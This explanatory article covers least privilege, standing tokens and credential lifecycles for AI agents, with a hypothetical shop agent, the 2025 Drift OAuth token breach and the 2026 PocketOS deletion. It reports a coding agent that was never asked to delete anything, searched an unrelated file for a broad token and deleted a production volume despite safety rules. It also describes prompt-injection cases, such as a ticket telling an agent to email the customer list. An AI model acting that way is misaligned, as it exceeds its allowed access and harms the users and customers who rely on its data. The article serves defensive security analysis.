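# Least privilege and the credential lifecycle of AI agents with standing tool access

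## How AI agents get access and why it outlasts the task

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own sequence of actions towards a goal. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a database. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each turn of the loop, the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next call based on that result.

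A system acts on a call only if it accepts the caller's credential, which is anything the system takes as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Every credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources that it permits. Agents' credentials commonly permit more than the work requires, and they commonly stay valid after the task, the project or even the agent has ended. Administrators have long struggled with both problems in the accounts of employees and ordinary programs, and most of the available numbers come from those accounts.

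In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop sets up a support agent with three tools, which let it read tickets, read and edit records in the customer database, and send email. A customer writes that she has moved house. To handle her ticket, the agent must read it, look up her record, change the address and send a reply. But its database key lets it read and edit every field of every record and has no end date, so the agent keeps that access after it has updated her address.

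The shop has broken the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This implies a time limit, since no privileges are necessary once the job is complete. The principle still has wide support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing agent risk in the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

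The shop's key gives standing access, meaning permission that stays valid between tasks. The alternative is just-in-time access, which a system grants when a task needs it and withdraws when the task ends. A permission is stale if it still works after the reason for granting it has ended.

Expiry ends a credential's validity at a time set when the system issued it, and revocation ends it sooner. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and disables the old one, so that stray copies stop working. Decommissioning permanently retires an agent, along with its account, its credentials, any permission it has passed on and its unfinished work. Stray copies are a risk because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. OAuth, a widely used standard for connecting one service to another, pairs a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token. A program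 presents the access token with each request and uses the refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

### Five routes to excess or stale permission

A developer created the shop's key for a prototype to test whether a model could handle tickets. She did not yet know which fields the agent would use, so she gave the key full read and write access and pasted it into a configuration file. (A token with more access than its purpose required also contributed to the PocketOS deletion of 2026, described below.) The prototype worked, and the shop put it into service with the same file. After that, replacing the key risked an outage, while leaving it in place caused no visible problems.

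Developers do leave keys in such files. Many connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes how the credential can be written into the tool server's own code, supplied to the server when it starts, or stored in the configuration of the agent's client. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that a scan of public code found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets, and connection strings for PostgreSQL databases made up 14%. The shop's developer also pasted a connection string into her file. Both companies sell security products, and GitGuardian markets a platform for securing the credentials of programs, so each has a commercial interest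 in the problem looking large.

GitGuardian retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026, so at most about one in twelve of those still working at the start of 2025 stopped working that year. The sample contains only leaked credentials, and the count does not distinguish a key to a weather service from a key to a bank's records. Given their date, few of these credentials can have belonged to agents of the present kind. The retest is still strong evidence that people do not go back and revoke old keys, because a leak is about the best reason an owner could have to do so. New secrets also keep leaking. GitGuardian's *AI secrets spread fast* reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% on the year, and attributes part of the rise to the larger number of developers.

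Many organisations also fail to rotate keys that have not leaked. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 45% of organisations on Amazon's cloud had access keys they had not rotated for at least six months. On Google's cloud, more than half had unrotated keys for service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people.

An agent can also gain access through tools added after approval. Suppose a reviewer at the shop approves the agent's three tools before launch. Two months later, a colleague adds one tool that puts store credit on a customer's record and another that exports the customer table for the marketing team. Neither needs a new credential, because the database key already permits both operations. The review covered only the list of tools, and nobody reviewed the key, which set the actual limit on what the agent could do.

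The number of tools available to AI agents is growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on the world instead of only reading from it. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and several similar systems. These agents gain abilities through "skills", which are packages of instructions that may bring new tools. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. The agent can install a skill itself or change its own code, so its abilities may grow without anyone editing its list of tools. These figures count the tools and skills available, but they don't show how often agents have tools that their organisation's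 approval doesn't cover.

An agent may also start with too much access because a person gave it all of her own. Delegation means passing some of one's permissions to another agent or program, but here the person passes on all of them. If the shop's manager connects the support agent through her own account, the agent can reach the supplier contracts and the staff rota as well as the tickets. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a real example. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, the site where developers store and share code, with an older type of token that carries broad "repo" scope. The assistant then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools in that repository.

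Others can exploit access that an agent has beyond what its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented this. Users issue broader tokens to avoid having to create a new one for each task. The next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository.

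Credentials also get copied. The shop's agent gets tickets in German and starts a sub-agent, a second agent working under the first, to translate them and update the records. The quickest way to give the sub-agent access is to reuse the same database key. The database then cannot distinguish the two programs, and anyone who rotates the key must update it in both places or one program will stop working. Giving the sub-agent its own credential makes it identifiable, but somebody must remember to revoke that credential when the translation work stops. Surapani and colleagues write that sub-agents may introduce independent credentials and chances for authority to drift, whereas in a well-formed chain authority only shrinks as it passes down. Parkinson and colleagues add that tool servers may retain tokens, in which case a record of the permissions issued to the agent understates what the agent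 can cause. The evidence on copying concerns how these systems are designed, with no figure comparable to GitGuardian's for how common it is.

The remaining route begins when the developer leaves for another job. The shop closes her personal account on her last day, but the agent keeps running because it uses a service account, which is meant to keep working when staff leave. It is now an orphaned agent, one that still has access but no responsible owner. Her successor finds a key someone else created and a configuration file without comments, and leaves both alone because the agent is still answering tickets.

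Microsoft's report found that more than 60% of the identities it examined had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Among workload identities, which belong to programs, virtual machines and scripts, the share was above 80%, double the figure for 2021. Many of these presumably have no attentive owner, although the report did not measure ownership. A search for inactive accounts may also miss an orphaned agent. The shop's agent logs in every few minutes, so it would pass a 90-day activity check indefinitely. Finding it requires a record of who is responsible for each agent (see the guidance on owners and inventories discussed later).

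### Where the over-entitlement figures come from

Parkinson and colleagues begin their argument by citing a vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. They quote both figures correctly, but each measures something narrower than a reader would probably assume.

They cite a Microsoft blog post (2023) for the 1% figure, and the post repeats a finding from Microsoft's permissions report of the same year. Microsoft drew the finding from more than 500 risk assessments across the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, comparing the permissions that identities held with those they used. In the report, Microsoft recommends Entra Permissions Management, a product it sold at the time, as a remedy, and on the last page it invites readers to run a risk assessment with the product. Organisations that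 accept such an invitation are unlikely to be a random sample.

A bigger difficulty is the size of the denominator. The three clouds offered over 40,000 distinct permissions, and more than half of the identities were "super admins", which hold all permissions on all resources. Even an administrator who uses 400 permissions in her daily work scores only 1% if she holds 40,000. The report sets a 90-day window for calling an identity inactive but gives no time period for the 1% figure. An unused permission may also still be needed, since someone must be able to restore a backup if the database fails.

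Microsoft's other editions also found low usage. The *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covered 209 million identities in customers' clouds and found that they used 2% of 51,000 granted permissions. The change from 1% to 2% can't be read as an improvement, because the populations and apparently the measures differ. The reports can safely be taken to show that cloud identities hold far more permissions than they use. The exact percentage depends more on how many permissions the clouds offer than on anyone's carelessness.

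The 99.8% figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers with no product to sell. A GitHub workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test code whenever someone submits a change, and each run receives a token for the repository. The researchers collected 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories and found the field that limits the token's permissions in only 900 of them, or 0.2%. The other 99.8% relied on GitHub's default, which at the time was permission to read and write. The researchers classed these workflows as over-privileged because they held that such automation should not be able to change the code.

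Nobody compared the access each workflow held with the access it needed. Some workflows must have needed write access, because the researchers found their repositories by searching for events created by GitHub's own automation account, and they describe their data as focused on cases where modifying the repository is an expected side effect. The field was also very new. GitHub (2021) described it in April 2021, and the search for repositories ran only to July of that year. The same announcement introduced a setting that let an owner make read-only access the default for a whole repository or organisation. That setting does not appear in workflow files, so a count of files would miss it.

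The figure is still valuable as a measurement of defaults. GitHub (2023) conceded in February 2023 that read and write access was too permissive as a default and made read-only the default for new organisations and repositories outside an existing enterprise, but left existing ones unchanged. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, then compared two versions of the same 18,938 workflows, all from active projects that predate 2023. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

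The projects predated the new default, so the remaining workflows would normally still have had write access unless an owner had changed the setting by hand. The company that set the old default had publicly called it too broad, the fix was a line or two of text, and the projects were popular and actively maintained. Even so, the share of workflows without the line fell by only about ten percentage points over 21 months. Nobody has publicly criticised the breadth of the shop's database key, so it is probably less likely to be narrowed.

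### Why an agent's permissions are hard to list in advance

Suppose the furniture shop also runs a nightly script that copies new orders to the warehouse. The script's developer can read the code, find the two database operations it performs and grant only those. If the script attempts a third, something has gone wrong. Microsoft advises tracking the "predictable behavior patterns" of workload identities and cutting their permissions to fit, which depends on this kind of regularity.

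An agent's code does not show which permissions it will need. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill only describes how to reach a goal and does not fix a sequence of actions, as is commonly believed. The model decides at run time which tools to call, so the same skill can produce different calls depending on the context, the model and the task. One ticket leads the shop's agent to change an address, while the next, from a customer who has registered twice, leads it to merge two records and delete one. A month of logs without a merge therefore does not prove that the agent can do without permission to delete. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a single set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any particular task requires.

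This argument has limits, because the shop can still define the maximum access its agent should ever have, and can exclude the staff rota and the supplier contracts. But it cannot specify in advance the minimum access that tomorrow's first ticket will need. The gap between the maximum and the minimum is modest for an agent that handles a dozen kinds of request and very large for a general coding assistant.

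An agent could instead start with little access and ask for more when it needs it. A person then has to decide on these requests many times a day. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Reviewers who approve that often may well have stopped reading the prompts, although the rate alone doesn't show how many should have been refused.

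Hidden instructions make surplus access more dangerous. In prompt injection, an attacker places commands in material that the agent will read as data. For example, a ticket might contain a complaint about a table leg, followed by a request to email the full customer list to an outside address. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of adversarial instructions. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Conventional programs can have a similar weakness, but only if there is a defect in the code. Koishybayev and colleagues describe a GitHub plugin for turning issues into blog posts that would run arbitrary commands if an attacker wrote a suitable issue. A programmer can repair that plugin, but an agent that handles tickets has to take some direction from what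 customers write.

| | Person's account | Conventional service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability of actions | Moderate; a job description sets rough bounds | High; the code fixes the operations | Low; the model selects operations at run time |
| Speed | Human pace, mostly in working hours | Machine pace, on known operations | Machine pace, on operations selected along the way |
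| Exposure to instructions hidden in data | Deception, for example by phishing email | Through a flaw in the code | In ordinary use, whenever it reads outside text |
| Delegation | Usually through a colleague or administrator | Rare; a developer builds it in | Possible in mid-task, to sub-agents and tool servers |
| Event that ends the need for access | Departure or change of job | Retirement of the program | End of each task, and finally of the agent |

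An employee's departure normally leaves a record that an administrator can use to close her accounts. A program's retirement is a less reliable signal that access should end, as Microsoft's inactive workload identities suggest, but it happens only once. An agent's need for a particular permission may end many times a day. In the cycle that Pirch and colleagues describe, the agent's software waits for an event, runs the loop until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of steps reaches a limit, sends its reply and returns to waiting. No step in that cycle returns or revokes a credential. After the shop's agent has confirmed the new address and closed the ticket, the database, which holds no record of tickets, still accepts the agent's key.

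## The Drift breach of 2025: standing tokens held by a chat agent

An access token that stays valid after its task has ended can still be used by anyone who steals it. In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy customer records from many companies. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records and support tickets, and Drift's systems stored the tokens for these connections.

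The intruders were people, and the chat agent did not misbehave. A chat product with no AI in it could have lost the same tokens in the same way, so the case is evidence about the risks of standing access, not about an agent's judgment.

### How the intruders got the tokens and what they took

The break-in began in Salesloft's own systems, months before the thefts. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start to 22 March 2025 in findings posted on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They used personal access tokens, which GitHub issues to individual users, to search for secrets. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop pointed out in September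 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's later summary does not explain it either.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant. From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the intruders queried customers' Salesforce systems for accounts, users, sales opportunities and "cases", which are mostly support tickets. They exported large volumes of data and searched it for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The investigators believe the intruders mainly wanted credentials.

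Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers". Both may be true, since 700 could be a small share of Salesforce's customers, but Google's figure counts exposed organisations, not confirmed thefts.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published the most detailed log of a single theft. On 12 August at 22:14 UTC, an intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential and, one second later, requested a list of every type of record. Over the next four days, the intruder counted records, studied how support staff handled tickets and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the support cases in a bulk export that took 3 minutes and 22 seconds.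 The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds later to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support tickets, though Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the 104 tokens and replaced them all. Its scan looked for Cloudflare's own secrets, so the count probably misses passwords and keys for other companies' services. The intruders were testing the credentials they found. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they tried a Cloudflare customer's API token. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare suspects that it may have come from another Drift customer.

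### Why passwords and multi-factor login did not help

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. If her company requires a second factor, such as a code from her phone, she supplies it when she logs in. Salesforce then issues tokens, which Drift uses from that point on, whether or not she is at work. The intruders took over a permission she had already granted, so they never had to pass her login, and a stronger password would not have stopped them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, OAuth tokens bypass multi-factor login and last longer than standard sessions.

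Checking where requests came from did make a difference for Okta, a company that sells login and identity software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce system. They failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta has a commercial interest in promoting identity controls, but the control it credits here is a Salesforce setting, not an Okta product. Other customers could have used it too. Okta later wrote in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that Drift's network addresses were available before the attack, but that setting up the restrictions for both programs and staff took significant effort.

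### Who could revoke access, and what revocation broke

Salesloft detected the problem on 20 August and, working with Salesforce, revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection the same day. The revocation came twelve days after the first known theft, three days after Cloudflare's tickets were stolen, and two days after the last theft Google reported. Salesloft posted a public notice, but Cloudflare had no indication that it was affected until Salesloft and Salesforce contacted it on 23 August.

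The revocation covered only some of the credentials the intruders had. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not revoke for them.

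| Credential | Who could end its validity | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers at once | 20 August |
| Drift Email's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace | Google | About 28 August |
| API keys connecting Drift to other services | Each customer, in the other service's settings | When the customer acted on Salesloft's advice |
| Credentials pasted into stolen tickets | The owner or issuer of each credential | Cloudflare replaced its 104 tokens by 29 August |

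A customer could also have cut off Drift's access on its own at any time, as Cloudflare eventually did by disabling the Drift user account in its Salesforce system and revoking the connection's client secrets. But a customer had little reason to do so before it knew about the theft, and only Salesloft, Salesforce and Google could see the pattern across many customers.

Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to log in and authorise Drift again, which may have been premature. Mandiant's timeline for the intrusion runs to 5 September, so customers who reconnected promptly were giving new tokens to a product that investigators had not yet cleared. But Salesloft wrote at the time that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity, and no published account describes a theft using the new tokens.

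On 28 August, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection. Later that day it disabled every other Salesloft integration as a precaution, although Salesloft had found no sign that the intruders had misused them. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a log of the outage, shows that these integrations returned on 7 September. Until then, sales staff could not import records from Salesforce, their activity did not appear there, and Salesloft's forecasting tools were unavailable. According to Clari/Salesloft, its other AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. The company took Drift itself offline on 5 September, which removed the chat agent from customers' websites until the core product returned on 16 September.

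Customers also had to revoke the API keys they had given to Drift, then search their own Salesforce records for passwords and keys and replace any they found. Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce system, issued new secrets for all of them and began rotating those secrets weekly. It notified its affected customers on 2 September and urged them to replace any credential they had ever put in a support ticket. Revoking Drift's token did not disable these credentials, and the intruders already had copies.

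### Three changes that might have reduced the loss

The published accounts do not list the permissions that Drift held, so any argument for narrower scope has to start from what the intruders did. At Cloudflare, the credential let them list every type of record, read tickets and user details, and run a bulk export. A chat agent that passes on enquiries presumably needs to look up contacts and create records, but it has a less obvious need to copy all the old tickets.

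Without access to cases, the intruders could not have taken the ticket text, and Cloudflare would not have had 104 exposed tokens to replace. Dynatrace, a software company, is a rough comparison. It did not use Salesforce for support cases, and its exposed data was limited to business contact details, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website summarising victims' statements. Those details are still useful for phishing, and a narrower scope would probably not have protected them, because Drift plausibly needed them.

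Narrowing a token's scope reduces how much a thief can read, but what remains can still be harmful. The email tokens were already narrow, since each reached only mailboxes that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. Elastic, another software company, found that the intruders may have gained access to one of its email accounts, where a few messages contained credentials that might still have worked.

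Shorter grants would have given limited protection. The intruders had stolen refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so shortening the life of the access tokens alone would probably have achieved little. If the whole grant had expired every day, an administrator would have had to authorise Drift again each morning. At Cloudflare, the stolen credential would then have stopped working before the bulk export, which came about four and a half days after the first login. But the export took under four minutes, so an intruder who expected the credential to expire could have skipped most of the preparation. An intruder who still had access to Drift's systems could also have taken the next day's token.

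A monthly limit would be more convenient, but a token stolen at a random point in the month would have 15 days left on average, more than three times as long as the intruders needed at Cloudflare. Salesforce lets customers set an expiry on refresh tokens, but Replit, a coding platform that connects to Salesforce, tells customers whose connection keeps expiring to make sure this setting is off. Replit also suggests that they consider relaxing Salesforce's restrictions on network addresses, the same restrictions that protected Okta, if their security requirements allow it.

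Expiry might have been more useful earlier in the attack. If the GitHub tokens that the intruders used between March and June had been short-lived, their search for secrets might have ended before they reached Drift's systems. Salesloft has not published how long those tokens were valid. During the clean-up, it stopped using personal access tokens for its GitHub account.

Removing unused integrations would have had a narrower but very clear effect. SpyCloud, a security company, wrote that it was "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, but it still had a token to terminate when it learned that intruders might have used the Drift connection to reach its Salesforce data. If SpyCloud had removed the connection when it stopped using Drift, intruders could not have used it. The same rule would not have helped Cloudflare, which used Drift daily. Google's count of 700 does not separate current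 customers from former ones, so the total benefit is unknown. This is still the easiest of the three changes, because removing an unused integration doesn't disrupt anyone's work. The main work is keeping an inventory of integrations, without which a company may not know that an old one exists.

### One vendor with hundreds of customers' tokens

A company can narrow, shorten or remove a vendor's access, but it can't secure the place where the vendor stores the tokens. The confirmed victims included several security companies, among them Cloudflare, Zscaler, CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks. *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) reports that the company lost mostly business contact details, sales account data and basic case data. The intruders took records from these companies without breaching the companies' own products or networks.

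Storing the tokens together also made an attack more rewarding. The intruders had to break in only once, at Salesloft, rather than hundreds of times as they would have if each customer had kept its token on its own systems. That made it worthwhile to spend months on the attack. A customer that reviews Drift before buying it sees one chat agent and one connection to its own records. It has no particular reason to consider that hundreds of other companies' tokens make the shared store a more attractive target and so raise its own risk.

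Other vendors have since had similar breaches. From late October 2025, intruders stole tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and used them to get into its customers' Salesforce systems. Okta says the breach exposed the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta was a Gainsight customer too, and again reports that its controls kept the intruders out. In June 2026, Salesforce disconnected another outside app, Klue, after unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data (Salesforce, 2026).

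## The PocketOS deletion of 2026: a token with more power than its purpose

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, the company's own AI agent came across a token that nobody had meant it to use and deleted the live production database that customers relied on. Thieves used the tokens in the Drift breach, but no attacker was involved at PocketOS, so the case shows that surplus access can cause harm through a mistake alone.

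### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April, the day after the deletion. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its version three days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, one of its engineers. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

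On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a hosted database's files. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He did not know that it also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions.

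The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of the volume, which held production data. Railway's API accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

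### What came back, and when

Accounts of the recovery appear to contradict each other. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, also quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes.

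The 30 minutes are counted from when Cooper and Crane got in touch, whereas the 30 hours run from the deletion to Crane's post, when the data was still missing. Leib dates Crane's news of the recovery to Sunday 26 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane dated 27 April. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for at least 30 hours and probably for about two days. Its customers were working from the old backup by the 30-hour mark, so it was not offline for all of that time.

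The three-month-old backup was the newest one Crane could access, though newer copies existed. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Railway is the main source for the claim that all the data returned. Crane confirmed the recovery but did not publish a comparison of the records before and after. Any bookings that rental firms entered in the old copy over the weekend would also have had to be merged with the recovered data, and neither company describes how that went. Most likely the lasting loss was small, and the main damage was a weekend of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers.

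### The token's scope

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot restrict a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types of token existed and that Crane's had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

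Railway's *Public API* page supports Abdelwahab's account of environments and resources and Crane's account of operations. A customer can restrict a token to one environment of one project, but the page describes no way to create a token in the dashboard that can change domains without being able to delete volumes. Railway also offers OAuth tokens, which it intends for outside apps. According to a reply to brezzy1337 on Railway's forum, an OAuth token needs an administrator scope to delete a service, while a personal API token is not subject to that check.

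| Type of Railway token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (Crane's) | Everything the user can reach | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if the project was in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | No, going by the documentation |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Unclear |
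| OAuth token | Whatever the user approved | Probably only with an administrator scope |

Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is therefore doubtful. If Crane needed to manage the domains of his live service, a staging token would have been useless. A production token would have given access to the environment that held the database, and the documentation mentions no restriction that would have prevented it from being used to delete a volume there.

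Project tokens do fail for some operations. In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a forum thread from August 2026, a contributor reports that project tokens do not permit two kinds of change to a service's settings, and recommends a workspace token for both. But Railway tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access to the workspace. A developer who starts with a project token may soon have to replace it with one nearly as broad as Crane's.

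### Storage, delay and the agent's choice

Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. That is fair, but even a token limited to domains could have taken his customers' service off the web, so it would also have needed safer storage. The agent did not need the file containing the token for its task. If PocketOS had confined the agent to the staging files, or kept the token where the agent could not read it, the agent would not have found it, whatever the token's scope.

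An expiry date would probably also have helped. Abdelwahab calls the token "long-lived", and Railway's page on tokens mentions no option to set an end date. A company changes its domains only occasionally, so a token that expired an hour after each change would almost certainly have been useless to the agent that Friday afternoon. The PocketOS deletion is a better case for short lifetimes than the Drift breach.

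Railway already delayed deletions made in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, but not those made through its API. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same instruction sent by a program through the API took effect immediately, because automated deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out instructions at once. Railway's *Changelog* lists the restoring of deleted volumes in August 2025, so dashboard users had apparently had some protection for eight months. Railway's designers had guarded against mistakes by people using the dashboard and assumed that a program would send a deletion only if someone had written it to do so.

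Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet his own requirement, because an agent that can compose a deletion request can also fill in a name. A text message to a person would work better if she reads it carefully. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts, which gives some reason to doubt that she would.

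The remaining failure is the agent's choice. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it could have stopped and reported the mismatch. Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands capable of destroying a production environment, but neither prevented the call. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Cursor's guardrails were switched on and failed or did not cover this kind of command. A better choice would have saved the database, but the token would have stayed on the disk, where another agent or a thief could have used it.

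### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and many news reports repeated it.

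The reply is good evidence of what the model writes when a user confronts it with a disaster, but much weaker evidence of what caused the disaster. The model wrote it when the conversation already contained the command and a question from a man who had just lost his database. Such a question is likely to produce an apology that lists omitted precautions, whatever led to the call. The agent could have written that it "guessed" even if it had never considered which environment the volume belonged to, because that word fits the outcome.

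This doubt is supported by the rule the reply quotes, which forbids running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the rule's examples are ways of overwriting that history. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not apply, though a sensible colleague would have seen that the rule's intent covered the deletion too. The reply treats the agent as having ignored a clear prohibition when it had none to follow, which is a different problem.

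Investigators could check part of the reply against a log of the session, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it made the call. The agent's steps and any reasoning it wrote before the deletion would be more informative than its apology. Repeated runs of the same task with one change, such as a rule that mentions volumes, would also be more informative. Crane published the command and the reply, but not a full log.

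Commentators differed on how much weight the reply deserves. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised treating the details with caution because the chatbot had reported some of them itself. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, calls the reply "revealing" and concludes that the cause was a failure of access control. His conclusion is reasonable, and the command and the token's permissions are enough to support it without the reply.

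### Does a reversible deletion make narrow scope less necessary?

Within days, Railway changed its API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Under these rules, the same agent with the same token could still have made the mistake, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have reversed it himself. PocketOS might still have had a short interruption, but its customers would have kept their bookings.

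For deletions, then, the delay provides some of the protection that a narrow scope would. It also covers agents that need permission to delete. An agent that clears out old test volumes must be able to delete volumes, so restricting it by type of operation can't stop it from picking the wrong one. With the delay, Railway also doesn't have to predict which operations each customer's agent will need.

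The delay before a deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone notices in time. PocketOS's customers could hardly miss the loss of their bookings on a Saturday morning. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at five on a Friday afternoon and the staff return at nine on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the deletion can no longer be undone. The delay protects the volume as a whole, so it may not help if an agent uses a database password to erase the records inside. Recovery then depends on separate backups. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in a similar case Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

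Many harmful actions cannot be undone. If the furniture shop's support agent emails the customer list to an outsider, restoring the database does not undo the leak. Crane's token could presumably also have exposed the passwords and keys that PocketOS stored with Railway, since it allowed any action available to his account.

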